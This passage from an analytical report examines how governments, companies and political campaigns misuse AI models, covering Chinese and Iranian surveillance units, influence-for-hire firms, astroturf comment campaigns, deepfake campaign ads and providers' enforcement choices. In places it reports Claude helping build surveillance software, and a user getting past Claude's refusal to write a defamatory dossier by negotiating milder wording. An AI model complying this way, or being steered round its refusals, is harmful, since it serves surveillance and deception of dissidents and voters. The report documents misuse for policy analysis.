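| Chinese municipal cyber police unit | Monitored online opinion, queried a government surveillance database and wrote daily reports |
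| Chinese local state security bureau | Wrote daily briefings on dissidents abroad and a staff manual on using AI |
| Chinese religious affairs intelligence desk | Compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures |
| Probable contractor for Chinese state security | Profiled Uyghurs in Syria and tried to recruit informants |
| Two Iranian security units | Built tools for a shared surveillance system and picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor |

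OpenAI described similar activity in its October 2025 threat report. It had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Some of the users had asked ChatGPT to help with proposals for monitoring social media on a large scale.

Most of this work is clerical. Anthropic reports that the religious affairs operation, which once needed many teams of analysts, now consists of one office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. A government that once had to choose which dissidents to watch could now watch many more of them.

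Claude refused explicit requests from the Iranian units for profiling and propaganda, but it helped with much of the software behind the same surveillance. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention by Anthropic's safeguards.

### Why no US agency appears

None of the surveillance or influence cases in Anthropic's report involves an agency of the US government, which is both the company's home government and one of its customers. The absence of a published case is weak evidence that US agencies use Claude properly.

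A case reaches the public only if the provider can see the misuse, recognises it and decides to publish it. For a foreign office that is using an ordinary account, suppose the chances are 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5. For a contracted domestic agency, suppose they are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.1, because the agency may work on a classified network and the provider has a relationship to protect. These figures are invented. Among 100 foreign offices that misuse the model, the provider would publish about ten cases:

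100 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 10

Among 100 domestic agencies that do the same, it would publish an average of 0.25:

100 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.25

If 100 agencies were misusing the model and the cases were independent, there would be about a 78% chance that the provider would publish no domestic case. The chance of recognition may also be lower than 0.25 for an agency with a government exception.

Providers have defensible reasons to publish only some cases of misuse. Anthropic publishes notable and novel cases so that other companies can recognise similar activity, and a domestic agency's breach might involve classified facts or be easier to settle in private. But cases chosen for novelty are a poor guide to how often each kind of state misuses AI. A provider also takes little commercial risk when it exposes a Chinese police unit that was never allowed to buy its product.

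Attribution is a separate problem because providers identify users mainly from their own data, such as account details and what people type. Anthropic is highly confident that the Iranian units belonged to security bodies, but has only low confidence that the user who targeted Uyghurs was a contractor and not a state office. Outside evidence sometimes helps. A tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and the investigators independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic reports no comparable outside confirmation in the UAE and Mali cases.

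The evidence on Flock has a different bias, toward places whose laws help expose misuse. Reporters and residents could obtain search logs through public records requests, and some states make misuse of plate readers a crime. Police forces in countries without such laws may abuse similar cameras just as often and never appear in a database. Records laws could also expose misuse of chatbots if agencies kept their conversations, but mostly not misuse by intelligence services or on classified networks.

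## Companies as customers

Public records requests exposed much of the police misuse of Flock's cameras, but they rarely work on private companies. Evidence about companies comes mostly from lawsuits, leaks, providers' reports of bans, and the files of public bodies that the companies deal with.

Some companies sell misuse itself, such as covert manipulation or surveillance. Others harm people in the course of ordinary business, such as selling insurance or renting out property. Contractors can also shield the client who ordered the work, because the client's name never appears on the account.

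### Firms that sell manipulation and surveillance

LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, practised what Anthropic calls influence-as-a-service, the covert manipulation of public opinion for paying clients. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. LKM had Claude write some from scratch and adapt others from real news stories, in a fixed format that software could publish automatically. Sometimes it had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, or add politics to a story that had none. The articles carried the bylines of invented journalists and were promoted by more than 250 fake accounts on X.

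The sites looked like independent local newsrooms, but they shared hosting that led back to one operator. On 11 September 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

Anthropic concludes from the articles that LKM changed its slant to suit whoever was paying, but it could not confirm who any of the customers were. The conclusion is plausible, but LKM also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, and an agency that mainly wanted traffic might publish contradictory stories without any political client. The best evidence of a client is that the articles about Congo typically supported the government's position, but these 318 articles were less than 4% of the total. Most of the content Anthropic identified attracted little attention from real readers.

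In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform. It believes the user worked for or on behalf of S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group, with confidence ratings. The platform covered Iran and the Persian Gulf and sorted people into six groups: urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural. It also produced briefings in formal Arabic that looked like government documents and recommended counter-narratives. Anthropic thinks the intended customers were probably in the Gulf.

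The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had used its more intrusive methods on real targets. S2T described those methods in a brochure that Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, found in leaked Colombian military files. They included using fake accounts to infiltrate private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collecting the members' names and then trying to break into their devices. Forbidden Stories published its investigation in February 2023, more than three years before the ban, so a provider could have found it by searching for S2T's name. The search would have helped only if the customer had signed up under that name, and Anthropic does not say whether it did.

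Like LKM, S2T is a real business, and nothing suggests that Anthropic knew what its account was for. The same is true of an Istanbul technology company that sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. These firms' use of Claude was also relatively easy to classify as misuse, because few honest businesses need hundreds of fake personas.

### The comments against clean air rules

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, southern California's air regulator, rejected rules to reduce sales of new gas heaters by seven votes to five. The district's staff had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but the board received more than 20,000 opposing these rules.

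The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, reported that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had taken credit for the campaign. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

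The most serious allegation is that some comments were sent in people's names without their consent. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the regulator's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a comment and three said they knew nothing about it. Between three and 170 of the 172 comments could therefore have been unauthorised.

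There were other suspicious signs. Several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. About one in 25 of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 genuine comments, assuming one message each.

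It is even less certain that AI wrote the comments. The Times article described AI's role as unclear, despite the headline on the reprint. Clevinger later denied using AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. According to Planning Magazine, language patterns and metadata made the regulator's staff suspicious, but they did not definitively conclude that the comments were AI-generated.

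Agency insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But the board was also under other pressure. Klink said almost 40 local governments had opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any penalties on gas appliances.

Mass comment campaigns are an old and lawful practice. Brookings' *More than spam* examined campaigns on rules proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Of 57 rules that attracted a campaign, only five had campaigns from industry but not from advocacy groups. A supporter who agrees to send a letter that somebody else or an AI model drafted is still expressing a view. An organiser who attaches a name without permission deceives the regulator about what the public wants and takes away the named person's control over the opinions expressed in their name.

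California has since made part of this conduct illegal. The state's earlier law on bots covered only deception meant to sell something or influence an election, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1159* (2026). The new law prohibits knowingly using AI "to falsely represent that a natural person" dealt with a government agency (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026.

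If Clevinger is right that CiviClick did not use AI, this ban would not have applied to the campaign, even if every name was false. Laws against fraud or identity theft might have. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill because they thought it would obstruct public participation and do little about fraud. State lawmakers had already asked California's attorney general to investigate the campaign, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the air rules.

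The published accounts do not identify any AI model or provider behind CiviClick's tools. OpenAI's current ban on lobbying would cover such a campaign even if every sender had consented. In June 2025, Anthropic also prohibited promoting political issues, but it now allows honest advocacy, so it might allow a similar campaign with Claude if the senders had consented.

### Medical cover and rents

Health insurers and landlords have faced lawsuits over software that makes or guides decisions about large numbers of people. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that it had used a tool called nH Predict to end payments early for care after patients left hospital. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with earlier patients. UnitedHealth replied that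 the tool only guides care and does not decide what the insurer covers. In February 2025, a judge dismissed several claims but allowed the families to pursue those for breach of contract.

The families alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of over 90%, because patients who appealed a refusal won that often. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which at least 18 would succeed. Those successes are poor evidence about the other 9,980 refusals, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But such a low appeal rate would give an insurer a reason to keep a bad tool, because the insurer would save money on almost every wrongful refusal.

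Human review may not provide much protection. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another large insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had already matched the claims against a list of tests and diagnoses. Cigna said the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, and was meant to speed up payments for routine procedures.

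RealPage, a Texas company, makes software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued it under competition law. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases, which its software used to recommend prices to all of them. Landlords normally have to guess what their rivals charge and may cut rents to fill empty flats. If they all follow recommendations based on each other's data, they have less reason to compete.

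RealPage denied breaking the law and did not admit wrongdoing in the settlement that the department proposed in November 2025. Under the settlement, RealPage's software would stop using competitors' confidential data to set current rents, and the company could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. California has extended its competition law to cover algorithmic pricing from January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

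| Case | Did it involve a general-purpose model? | Did the provider know? | Did the use break the provider's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments through CiviClick | Unknown; CiviClick denies using AI | CiviClick ran the campaign; nobody has publicly identified a model provider | Depends on the model and possibly on the senders' consent |
| UnitedHealth's predictions | No, a specialised tool | The tool came from a company in UnitedHealth's own group | No outside provider's policy is known to have applied |
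| Cigna's refusals | No, and no AI at all by Cigna's account | Cigna ran the system itself | No outside provider's policy is known to have applied |
| RealPage's rents | No, specialised pricing software | Yes, RealPage designed the product | No; landlords used the product as RealPage intended |

None of these cases shows a general-purpose provider tolerating or stopping a company's misuse. In the insurance cases, the supplier and the customer belonged to the same business. In the rent case, the authorities accused the provider itself. An insurer could now do similar work with a general-purpose model, and the model's provider, as an outside company, could object. Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" high-stakes recommendations, and a 1.2-second review would hardly meet that requirement. But Anthropic would see only the model's recommendation, not how long the doctor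 spent on it, which the insurer's own system would record.

### When ordinary business becomes misuse

Companies often harm people in ways that are legal and that most people wouldn't call wrong. An insurer has to refuse some claims, and a landlord who raises the rent leaves the tenant poorer. If misuse included every business decision that somebody resented, the term would be useless, and AI providers would end up judging insurance policies and rents.

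Whether a company intended wrongful harm depends on the facts of the case. An insurer misuses an unreliable tool if its managers know about the errors and keep using the tool because few patients appeal. A landlord who asks a chatbot to find the highest rent that public listings support is bargaining hard, but landlords who knowingly pool confidential data to avoid competing are misusing the software, even where competition law does not yet prohibit this. A comment campaign becomes misuse when its organisers use people's names without their consent.

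A model provider would rarely learn any of these facts from a customer's prompts. Courts are better placed to decide whether a company acted wrongfully, because they can order it to hand over internal emails and require its managers to testify under oath. But courts are slow, and the UnitedHealth suit was still at an early stage more than a year after the families filed it.

Some conduct remains disputed even when the facts are clear. Suppose an insurer uses an accurate model to find every claim that its contract allows it to refuse, including many that its staff used to approve out of sympathy or because they lacked time to review them. Patients would be worse off, but the insurer would be keeping to a contract they had accepted. Whether this is wrong depends on what one thinks insurers owe sick people beyond the contract, and an AI provider has no special authority on that question.

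### Contractors who shield their clients

A client that wants deniable work can hire a firm to do it. If the AI provider finds out and closes the firm's account, the client can hire another firm.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT for a political campaign. The company had the model analyse social media posts about President Bongbong Marcos and suggest themes for replies. It then used the model to write large batches of comments, each up to ten words long, most of which praised Marcos or criticised his vice-president, Sara Duterte. The comments appeared on TikTok and Facebook under accounts with few or no followers. The company also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches about the campaign, probably for its current client and possible new ones.

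OpenAI does not identify the client. The pitches described five TikTok channels that promoted the president's agenda, but a political ally, a donor or a business seeking favour could have paid for them. The campaign produced thousands of comments, but they reached few people. It generated several hundred comments for one Facebook news post, which received about 23,000 in total. OpenAI banned the accounts and believes the same users then tried several times to return.

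The second case comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which attributes a group of accounts to people who probably worked on the social media team of an unnamed private Chinese technology company. The company's clients were probably provincial governments. The users posed as Americans and had ChatGPT write comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked for comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, but the model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him.

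The governments could deny involvement in the work, but the company was not an approved customer. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and the users reached them through VPNs. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since it depends on the data centres that the campaign attacked. It nevertheless found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity and placed the campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale.

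A dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area shows how hard it is to trace money through several organisations. While the region's air regulator was considering delaying a rule to phase out gas water heaters, it received at least 85 letters from a software company that uses AI, according to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026). The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the software company. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not agreed to the messages sent in their names.

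Chevron, which owns a refinery in the region, gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the Council was campaigning against the rules. The Council did not answer Green's questions about what the money was for, and Chevron did not comment. Chevron is a member of the Council and may have been paying for something else. Even if it paid for the campaign, it may not have known how the letters would be produced.

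A client's ignorance matters because misuse requires intent. A company that pays an agency for "community outreach" and expects real letters has not misused AI if the agency forges them with AI. This gives a less honest client a reason not to ask about methods. The agency can claim that it was only following instructions. If the contract is vague enough, investigators may be unable to prove what either intended.

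Lobbying disclosures revealed Chevron's payment, and a leak revealed S2T's services. Providers rarely have such evidence, but their contracts could require agencies to name the client behind any political work and to keep the client's written instructions for an auditor. Some honest agencies might object that their clients expect confidentiality, and others could lie by naming a shell company. The requirement would still help in cases like LKM's, because the provider could close an account for a false answer alone, which would be easier to prove than the purpose of thousands of articles.

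### Small vendors and large customers

The companies that Anthropic and OpenAI have named in these cases are agencies and specialised vendors. Microsoft publicly disabled services for a very large customer, Israel's defence ministry, but that was a government customer. Nobody can reliably compare how often providers act against small and large companies, because providers publish selected cases and may settle others in private.

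Large companies may misuse AI less than small ones. They have lawyers, compliance staff, valuable reputations and many employees who could report wrongdoing. A bank or supermarket can also make good profits without deceiving people, whereas a firm that sells fake accounts depends on deception. When a large company does want to misuse AI and be able to deny it, it can hire a small company, so the misuse appears on the small company's account. Published cases would then understate large companies' role even if providers treated all their customers alike.

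The other explanation is that providers monitor large companies less and name them less often. Large customers are more likely to qualify for reduced monitoring, and a provider that offends one has more revenue to lose and faces a customer that can afford to sue over a public accusation. Their misuse may also be harder to recognise because it sits among millions of legitimate requests. A provider that spots a problem at a large bank can call the bank's lawyers and have it corrected without publishing anything. That may be the quickest way to stop the harm, but outsiders never learn about the misuse.

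Large companies would also be scarce in threat reports simply because there are few of them. Suppose a provider has 100,000 small business customers and 500 large ones, and one in 1,000 of each misuses its model. It would then have about 100 small misusers and, on average, half a large one. If it publicly named 5% of misusers regardless of size, it would name about five small companies and would almost certainly name no large ones. Now suppose that large companies misused the model ten times as often, so that five of them did. There would still be a 77% chance that the provider named none of the five:

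0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

These figures are invented, but they show that a lack of named large companies is weak evidence for either explanation. Counting cases also ignores how many people each one affects. LKM's 70 sites reached few real readers, while a large insurer's decisions affect millions of patients. A single case at such a company could do more harm than every small influence vendor in the providers' reports.

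Providers could make the comparison possible by publishing how many warnings, restrictions and suspensions they issue each year to customers of different sizes, with the number of customers in each group. They would not have to name any customers, and could include problems settled in private. If large companies received fewer penalties per customer, outsiders would still need to know how closely the provider had monitored each group. An auditor could review a random sample of accounts from each group under the same rules, including accounts with reduced monitoring if the customer still has the logs.

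## Political parties and campaigns as customers

Political parties lawfully produce thousands of campaign messages at every election, because persuading voters is their job. A provider has reason to be suspicious when a marketing agency has an AI model write thousands of political messages, but the same volume from a party doesn't prove misuse. The provider also needs to know whether the messages deceive people, which may depend on who will post them and under what name.

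The law is an inconsistent guide because it varies by place and even by date. According to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* (2026), Texas makes it a crime to distribute a deceptive deepfake (a realistic fake video) to harm a candidate or influence an election, but only in the 30 days before the vote, so the same video could be legal earlier in the campaign.

Fair enforcement can also look partisan. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that 49% of Democratic consultants, and a higher share of Republican consultants, used AI daily at work. Suppose one party's campaigns have 600 accounts with a provider, the other's have 300, and 2% of each group break the rules. A provider that caught every violator would ban 12 accounts from the first party and six from the second, and the first party could truthfully complain that it had lost twice as many.

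US providers already face accusations that their models are biased against conservatives. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) recalls that Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, made a politically neutral donation to support election infrastructure in 2020, and that Donald Trump later threatened him with prison. OpenAI says it has not donated to any candidate or super PAC, a US political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums. That removes one reason to suspect the company of political bias, but a banned campaign can still allege bias on other grounds.

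### Four kinds of campaign work

In open campaigning, a party tries to persuade people in its own name. It may exaggerate or be unfair, but voters know who is speaking and can discount what they hear.

Undisclosed synthetic media deceive voters about what happened. For example, a campaign could release a realistic AI video of a candidate taking a bribe without telling viewers that it is fake. A clear label would remove most of the deception.

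Fake grassroots support, also called astroturfing, deceives voters about who is speaking and how many people agree. A thousand fake posts can do this even if every sentence in them is true. Labelling the posts as AI-written would not help much unless the label also disclosed that one office had sent them all.

Voter suppression means discouraging people from voting or misleading them about how to vote. Two days before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, thousands of Democrats received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning the calls. Phillips' campaign denied knowing about them. The US communications regulator fined Kramer $6 million, but a jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges.

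### Synthetic media from official campaigns

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) is the official body that campaigns for Republicans in US Senate elections. On 17 October 2025, during a government shutdown, it posted a 30-second video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader. WYSO's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025) describes an AI-generated Schumer who grins and repeats "Every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this to a news outlet, but not on camera. In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, the committee's communications director, Joanna Rodriguez, defended the ad by saying that "video is a way for voters to see and hear it themselves". But the committee had invented the expression and tone of voice in the video.

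In March 2026, the NRSC released a video of nearly 90 seconds in which an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a Senate seat in Texas, reads out old social media posts that the real Talarico wrote. The Texas deepfake law did not apply because the video came out almost eight months before the election. The video had the words "AI-generated" in a corner, in what The Express Tribune (2026) called an "easy-to-miss font". The Schumer ad also had only a small watermark, according to NOTUS. Both ads disclosed who had made them, but some viewers could have mistaken the footage for real.

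Other campaigns have used no label. KEYT reported that an ad in the Texas Republican primary showed one candidate, Wesley Hunt, in fake scenes with a Pomeranian to portray him as a "show dog", and did not mention AI. Democrats use synthetic video too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a fake video of Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs, although few viewers would have believed it.

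The public does not know which tools made the two NRSC videos. Gizmodo's writer guessed from the Schumer ad's appearance that it was made with an online tool such as Google's Veo 3. Nobody can ask a tool's provider whether the campaign broke the rules without knowing which tool it used.

The evidence is better for an image that Texas governor Greg Abbott posted in June 2026, which appeared to show a female version of Talarico. PolitiFact (2026) checked the image with Google's Gemini, which indicated that Google's own AI had made or edited most or all of it. Google puts an invisible watermark in such images, and Gemini can detect it. Google is not known to have responded to Abbott's post.

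In one of the best-known examples outside the United States, the party of Pakistan's jailed former prime minister Imran Khan broadcast a speech in an AI copy of his voice in December 2023, over old pictures and footage. Khan had sent notes through his lawyers, and the party used ElevenLabs software to produce the audio. Captions identified the voice as AI-generated. ElevenLabs is not known to have objected. Khan had consented, and the AI voice let him campaign while the state held him in jail.

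### The Malaysian platform

Fake supporters were common online before generative AI. DFRLab's *#BotSpot* found that 17,600 Twitter accounts, most of them bots, spread two hashtags against Malaysia's opposition coalition before the 2018 election. Anthropic's September threat report includes a request to inflate the online popularity of that coalition's leader, Anwar Ibrahim, who is now prime minister.

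Anthropic describes a commercial election-manipulation platform with "clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. Its operators used Claude to build and run several connected parts:

- A targeting system combined census and election data with millions of voter records. It covered all 222 parliamentary constituencies and looked for divisions over race, religion and royalty.
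- About 1,000 fake accounts on X posed as real people. The software made each one behave normally for a while before using it, and regularly changed its internet address.
- A dashboard let the user choose how many artificial views each target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account.
- A fake news site called Malaysia Pulse rewrote genuine Malaysian stories. It also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without naming them.
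- Fabricated dossiers accused an opposition politician and civil society groups of wrongdoing.

Claude refused some requests, including after it recognised one dossier as political defamation, but the user negotiated milder wording and continued. The dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for a senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and a company selling artificial popularity has reason to inflate them. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into real communities.

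BBS denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval". According to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026), the company was investigating whether someone previously associated with it had used its name, and planned to file a criminal complaint. Anthropic has not published enough information for outsiders to settle the dispute.

The evidence against Anwar or his party is much weaker. Someone asked for views supporting him, but that person could have been a paying client, an unpaid admirer or a salesperson preparing a demonstration. Anthropic does not report that his party bought anything.

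The platform's operators had sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one. The day after the threat report appeared, the MCMC denied involvement and said it would ask Anthropic for an explanation. On 23 November, the deputy communications minister told parliament that the investigation had made no further progress because Anthropic had not replied (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). An opposition member complained that she had given the same answer on 11 November. The same member had raised the allegations about Anwar in October, and a vice-president of Anwar's party declined to say whether the prime minister should address them (Mazrul, 2026, *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations*).

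The artificial views would have helped the leader of the government that the MCMC reports to. Anthropic could help by answering the MCMC, but it would have to be careful about giving a government information on people who may have worked for or against its leader. A court or an all-party committee would be a safer recipient.

### How firmly a party is tied to each operation

Anthropic's report covers three more political operations, in which the evidence of a party's involvement ranges from strong to very thin.

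One person in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in favour of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A program called "fake_news_3.py" had Claude write batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The person produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. They intended the output for video streams aimed at villagers with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic saw matching videos on several platforms but found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

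The second operation promoted the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI). At least four of the people involved worked for the NCRI's official media. They had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The operation used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. It also sorted people there by city, occupation, political views and arrest history. If these files leaked, the Iranian authorities could use them to find opponents, so the operation may have endangered people the MEK wanted to recruit.

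In Kenya, a single user had Claude write batches of 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous comments. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user ran the same process for shops and other retail brands, which suggests the user was a marketer for hire. The posts did not spread beyond a small circle of fake accounts and local influencers. Anthropic began investigating after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

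| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Evidence of a link to a party | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | BBS, which denies it | A request for views for the prime minister | Weak for any party; stronger for the company |
| Bangladesh | One person | The content always favoured the Awami League | Weak; no proof that the party was involved |
| MEK | At least four staff of official NCRI media, among others | Jobs, an approval committee and references to MEK leaders | Strong for the organisation's staff; central direction is likely but unverified |
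| Kenya | One person whose identity is unknown | Tone and hashtags | Weak; "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition |

Content that favours a party is poor evidence that the party is behind it. Supporters make such material without pay, and agencies make it in the hope of being hired. A rival could also run a clumsy campaign in a party's favour and wait for a provider to expose it. A provider that names a party on this evidence shortly before an election could seriously and unfairly damage the party. There is no such doubt about the NRSC videos, because the committee published them itself.

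The MEK operation is the only one with strong evidence that a political organisation's own people were involved, and the MEK is an exiled movement that cannot stand in Iranian elections. These cases show that people use AI for covert politics on behalf of many parties, but not how often the parties themselves order it.

### Dean.Bot and OpenAI's campaigning rule

OpenAI's first known action against a political campaign's use of its models came in January 2024. We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting Dean Phillips for the Democratic presidential nomination, had hired the start-up Delphi to build Dean.Bot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology and talked to voters in Phillips's style. It told them that it was an AI tool and not the real Phillips, according to Spectrum News (2024).

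OpenAI suspended Delphi's developer account anyway. It said the developer was "knowingly violating" its bans on political campaigning and on impersonating people without their consent, but Delphi's co-founder said the start-up had "incorrectly" believed the terms allowed the bot (GigaLaw's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate*). One of the super PAC's founders, Matt Krisiloff, had been chief of staff to OpenAI's chief executive, so the company did not exempt a well-connected customer in this case. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

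OpenAI said at the time that it did not yet know how effective its tools might be for "personalized persuasion", so it barred people from building campaign applications "until we know more".

Nearly three years later, OpenAI still bans mass campaign messages, but campaigns can use its tools to analyse polls, plan events, write internal memos, and draft speeches that a person will deliver. They can't use the tools to decide which voter should get which message, or to create messages tailored to individuals or groups, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". OpenAI also prohibits public campaign chatbots, so Dean.Bot would still break its rules.

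In an October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI confirmed that the ban on large-scale messaging covers images and video. A video like the NRSC's attack on Talarico would probably break that ban, even if a large label disclosed the use of AI. The company also refuses political adverts on its platform.

The rule allows a candidate to use ChatGPT to draft a speech that ten million people watch on television, but not to write 500 different text messages. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to ensure that a person publicly stands behind the words, but less so if the aim is to limit how many voters AI-written persuasion reaches.

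### Arguments over campaign bans

OpenAI now defends its limits as a way to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Elections add some urgency to this argument, because a correction may come too late if a deceptive message spreads the night before a vote.

Strict rules are also easier to enforce than a ban on deception alone. A provider can see that a user has asked for 50 tweets in different voices, but usually can't tell whether they will be posted by 50 real supporters or one person with 50 accounts. A provider that bans all mass campaigning also avoids having to judge whose claims about taxes or immigration are honest, which would quickly draw it into party politics.

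Critics can reply that a rule that is neutral on paper still helps candidates who need the tools least. Suppose two campaigns each want 200 versions of a leaflet, and a copywriter charges $50 per version. The bill is $10,000 for each campaign, which is 20% of a challenger's $50,000 budget but only 0.5% of an incumbent's $2 million. A model could do the work for both at almost no cost, so a ban on using one hurts the challenger much more. (These figures are invented.)

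Rich campaigns also have alternatives, such as paying engineers to run an open-weight model or buying specialised products. Some Republican consultants already use Aaru, which creates AI versions of voters and polls them on candidates and adverts. Incumbents have a further advantage because a government press office can praise a minister's record as public information, while an opponent's reply counts as campaigning. Khan's speech from prison is an extreme case in which a strict ban on synthetic campaign media would have helped the people in power.

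However, removing the bans might not help poor campaigns much. Writing a leaflet is cheap compared with printing and delivering it, and a rich campaign has better voter data for personalising messages. If delivery is the main cost, AI could widen the gap by helping the rich campaign make better use of its data. The argument that AI helps challengers is stronger on social media, where posting costs almost nothing, but fake supporters are also cheapest there. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is larger.

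A provider could avoid some of these drawbacks by letting registered campaigns produce messages at scale if they listed the websites and social media accounts where they would publish. If a campaign's text appeared on an unlisted account posing as an ordinary voter, the provider could treat that as a breach without judging whether the text was true. Bans on voter suppression and unlabelled realistic fakes would still apply to everyone. A new or poor party could register as easily as a rich one, as long as the provider accepted registration in any country where it did business and did not let a hostile government decide who qualified.

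Registration would not catch a party that hired an agency to do the work in secret. But it would give the provider a count of each party's accounts, which it could publish alongside the number it had suspended. In the example of the 600 and 300 accounts, voters could then see that the provider had suspended 2% of each party's accounts.

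## What refusals, suspensions and bans achieve

A provider that finds misuse can do several things short of closing the customer's account. It can also go further and tell others what the customer did. The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Who decides | How the customer can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model or a classifier, within seconds | The user can reword the request; the customer can apply for trusted access |
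| Warning | The provider's enforcement staff or an automated system | By explaining or correcting the use before losing anything |
| Technical limit, such as blocking one kind of search | The provider's product and policy staff | By negotiation |
| Loss of one service | Senior managers, if the customer is large | By giving the provider evidence that the use was allowed |
| Termination | The provider, under its contract | By appeal to the provider, or in court |
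| Disclosure to partners or the public | The provider's investigators, lawyers and executives | By public denial or a lawsuit, usually after the damage |

The order depends on the customer. A small marketing agency could lose all its clients after a public accusation, while a secret police force might not care.

A customer who contests a decision has to appeal to the company that made it or go to court. Large customers tend to get a better hearing than ordinary subscribers, who usually get an appeal form. Microsoft discussed its decision with Israel's defence ministry and let the ministry's representatives submit evidence that they had kept to the terms of service.

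Disclosing misuse is awkward when the customer is a government. Anthropic shares intelligence about misuse with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". The police are an obvious choice for reporting a ransomware gang, but they may work for the interior ministry that a provider wants to report. The provider would then have to go to other companies, a foreign government or the press.

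### What models refuse

A refusal can stop a harmful request without an investigation, and it doesn't depend on a manager's willingness to upset a customer. Developers decide in advance what their models should refuse, and some publish the principles behind those decisions.

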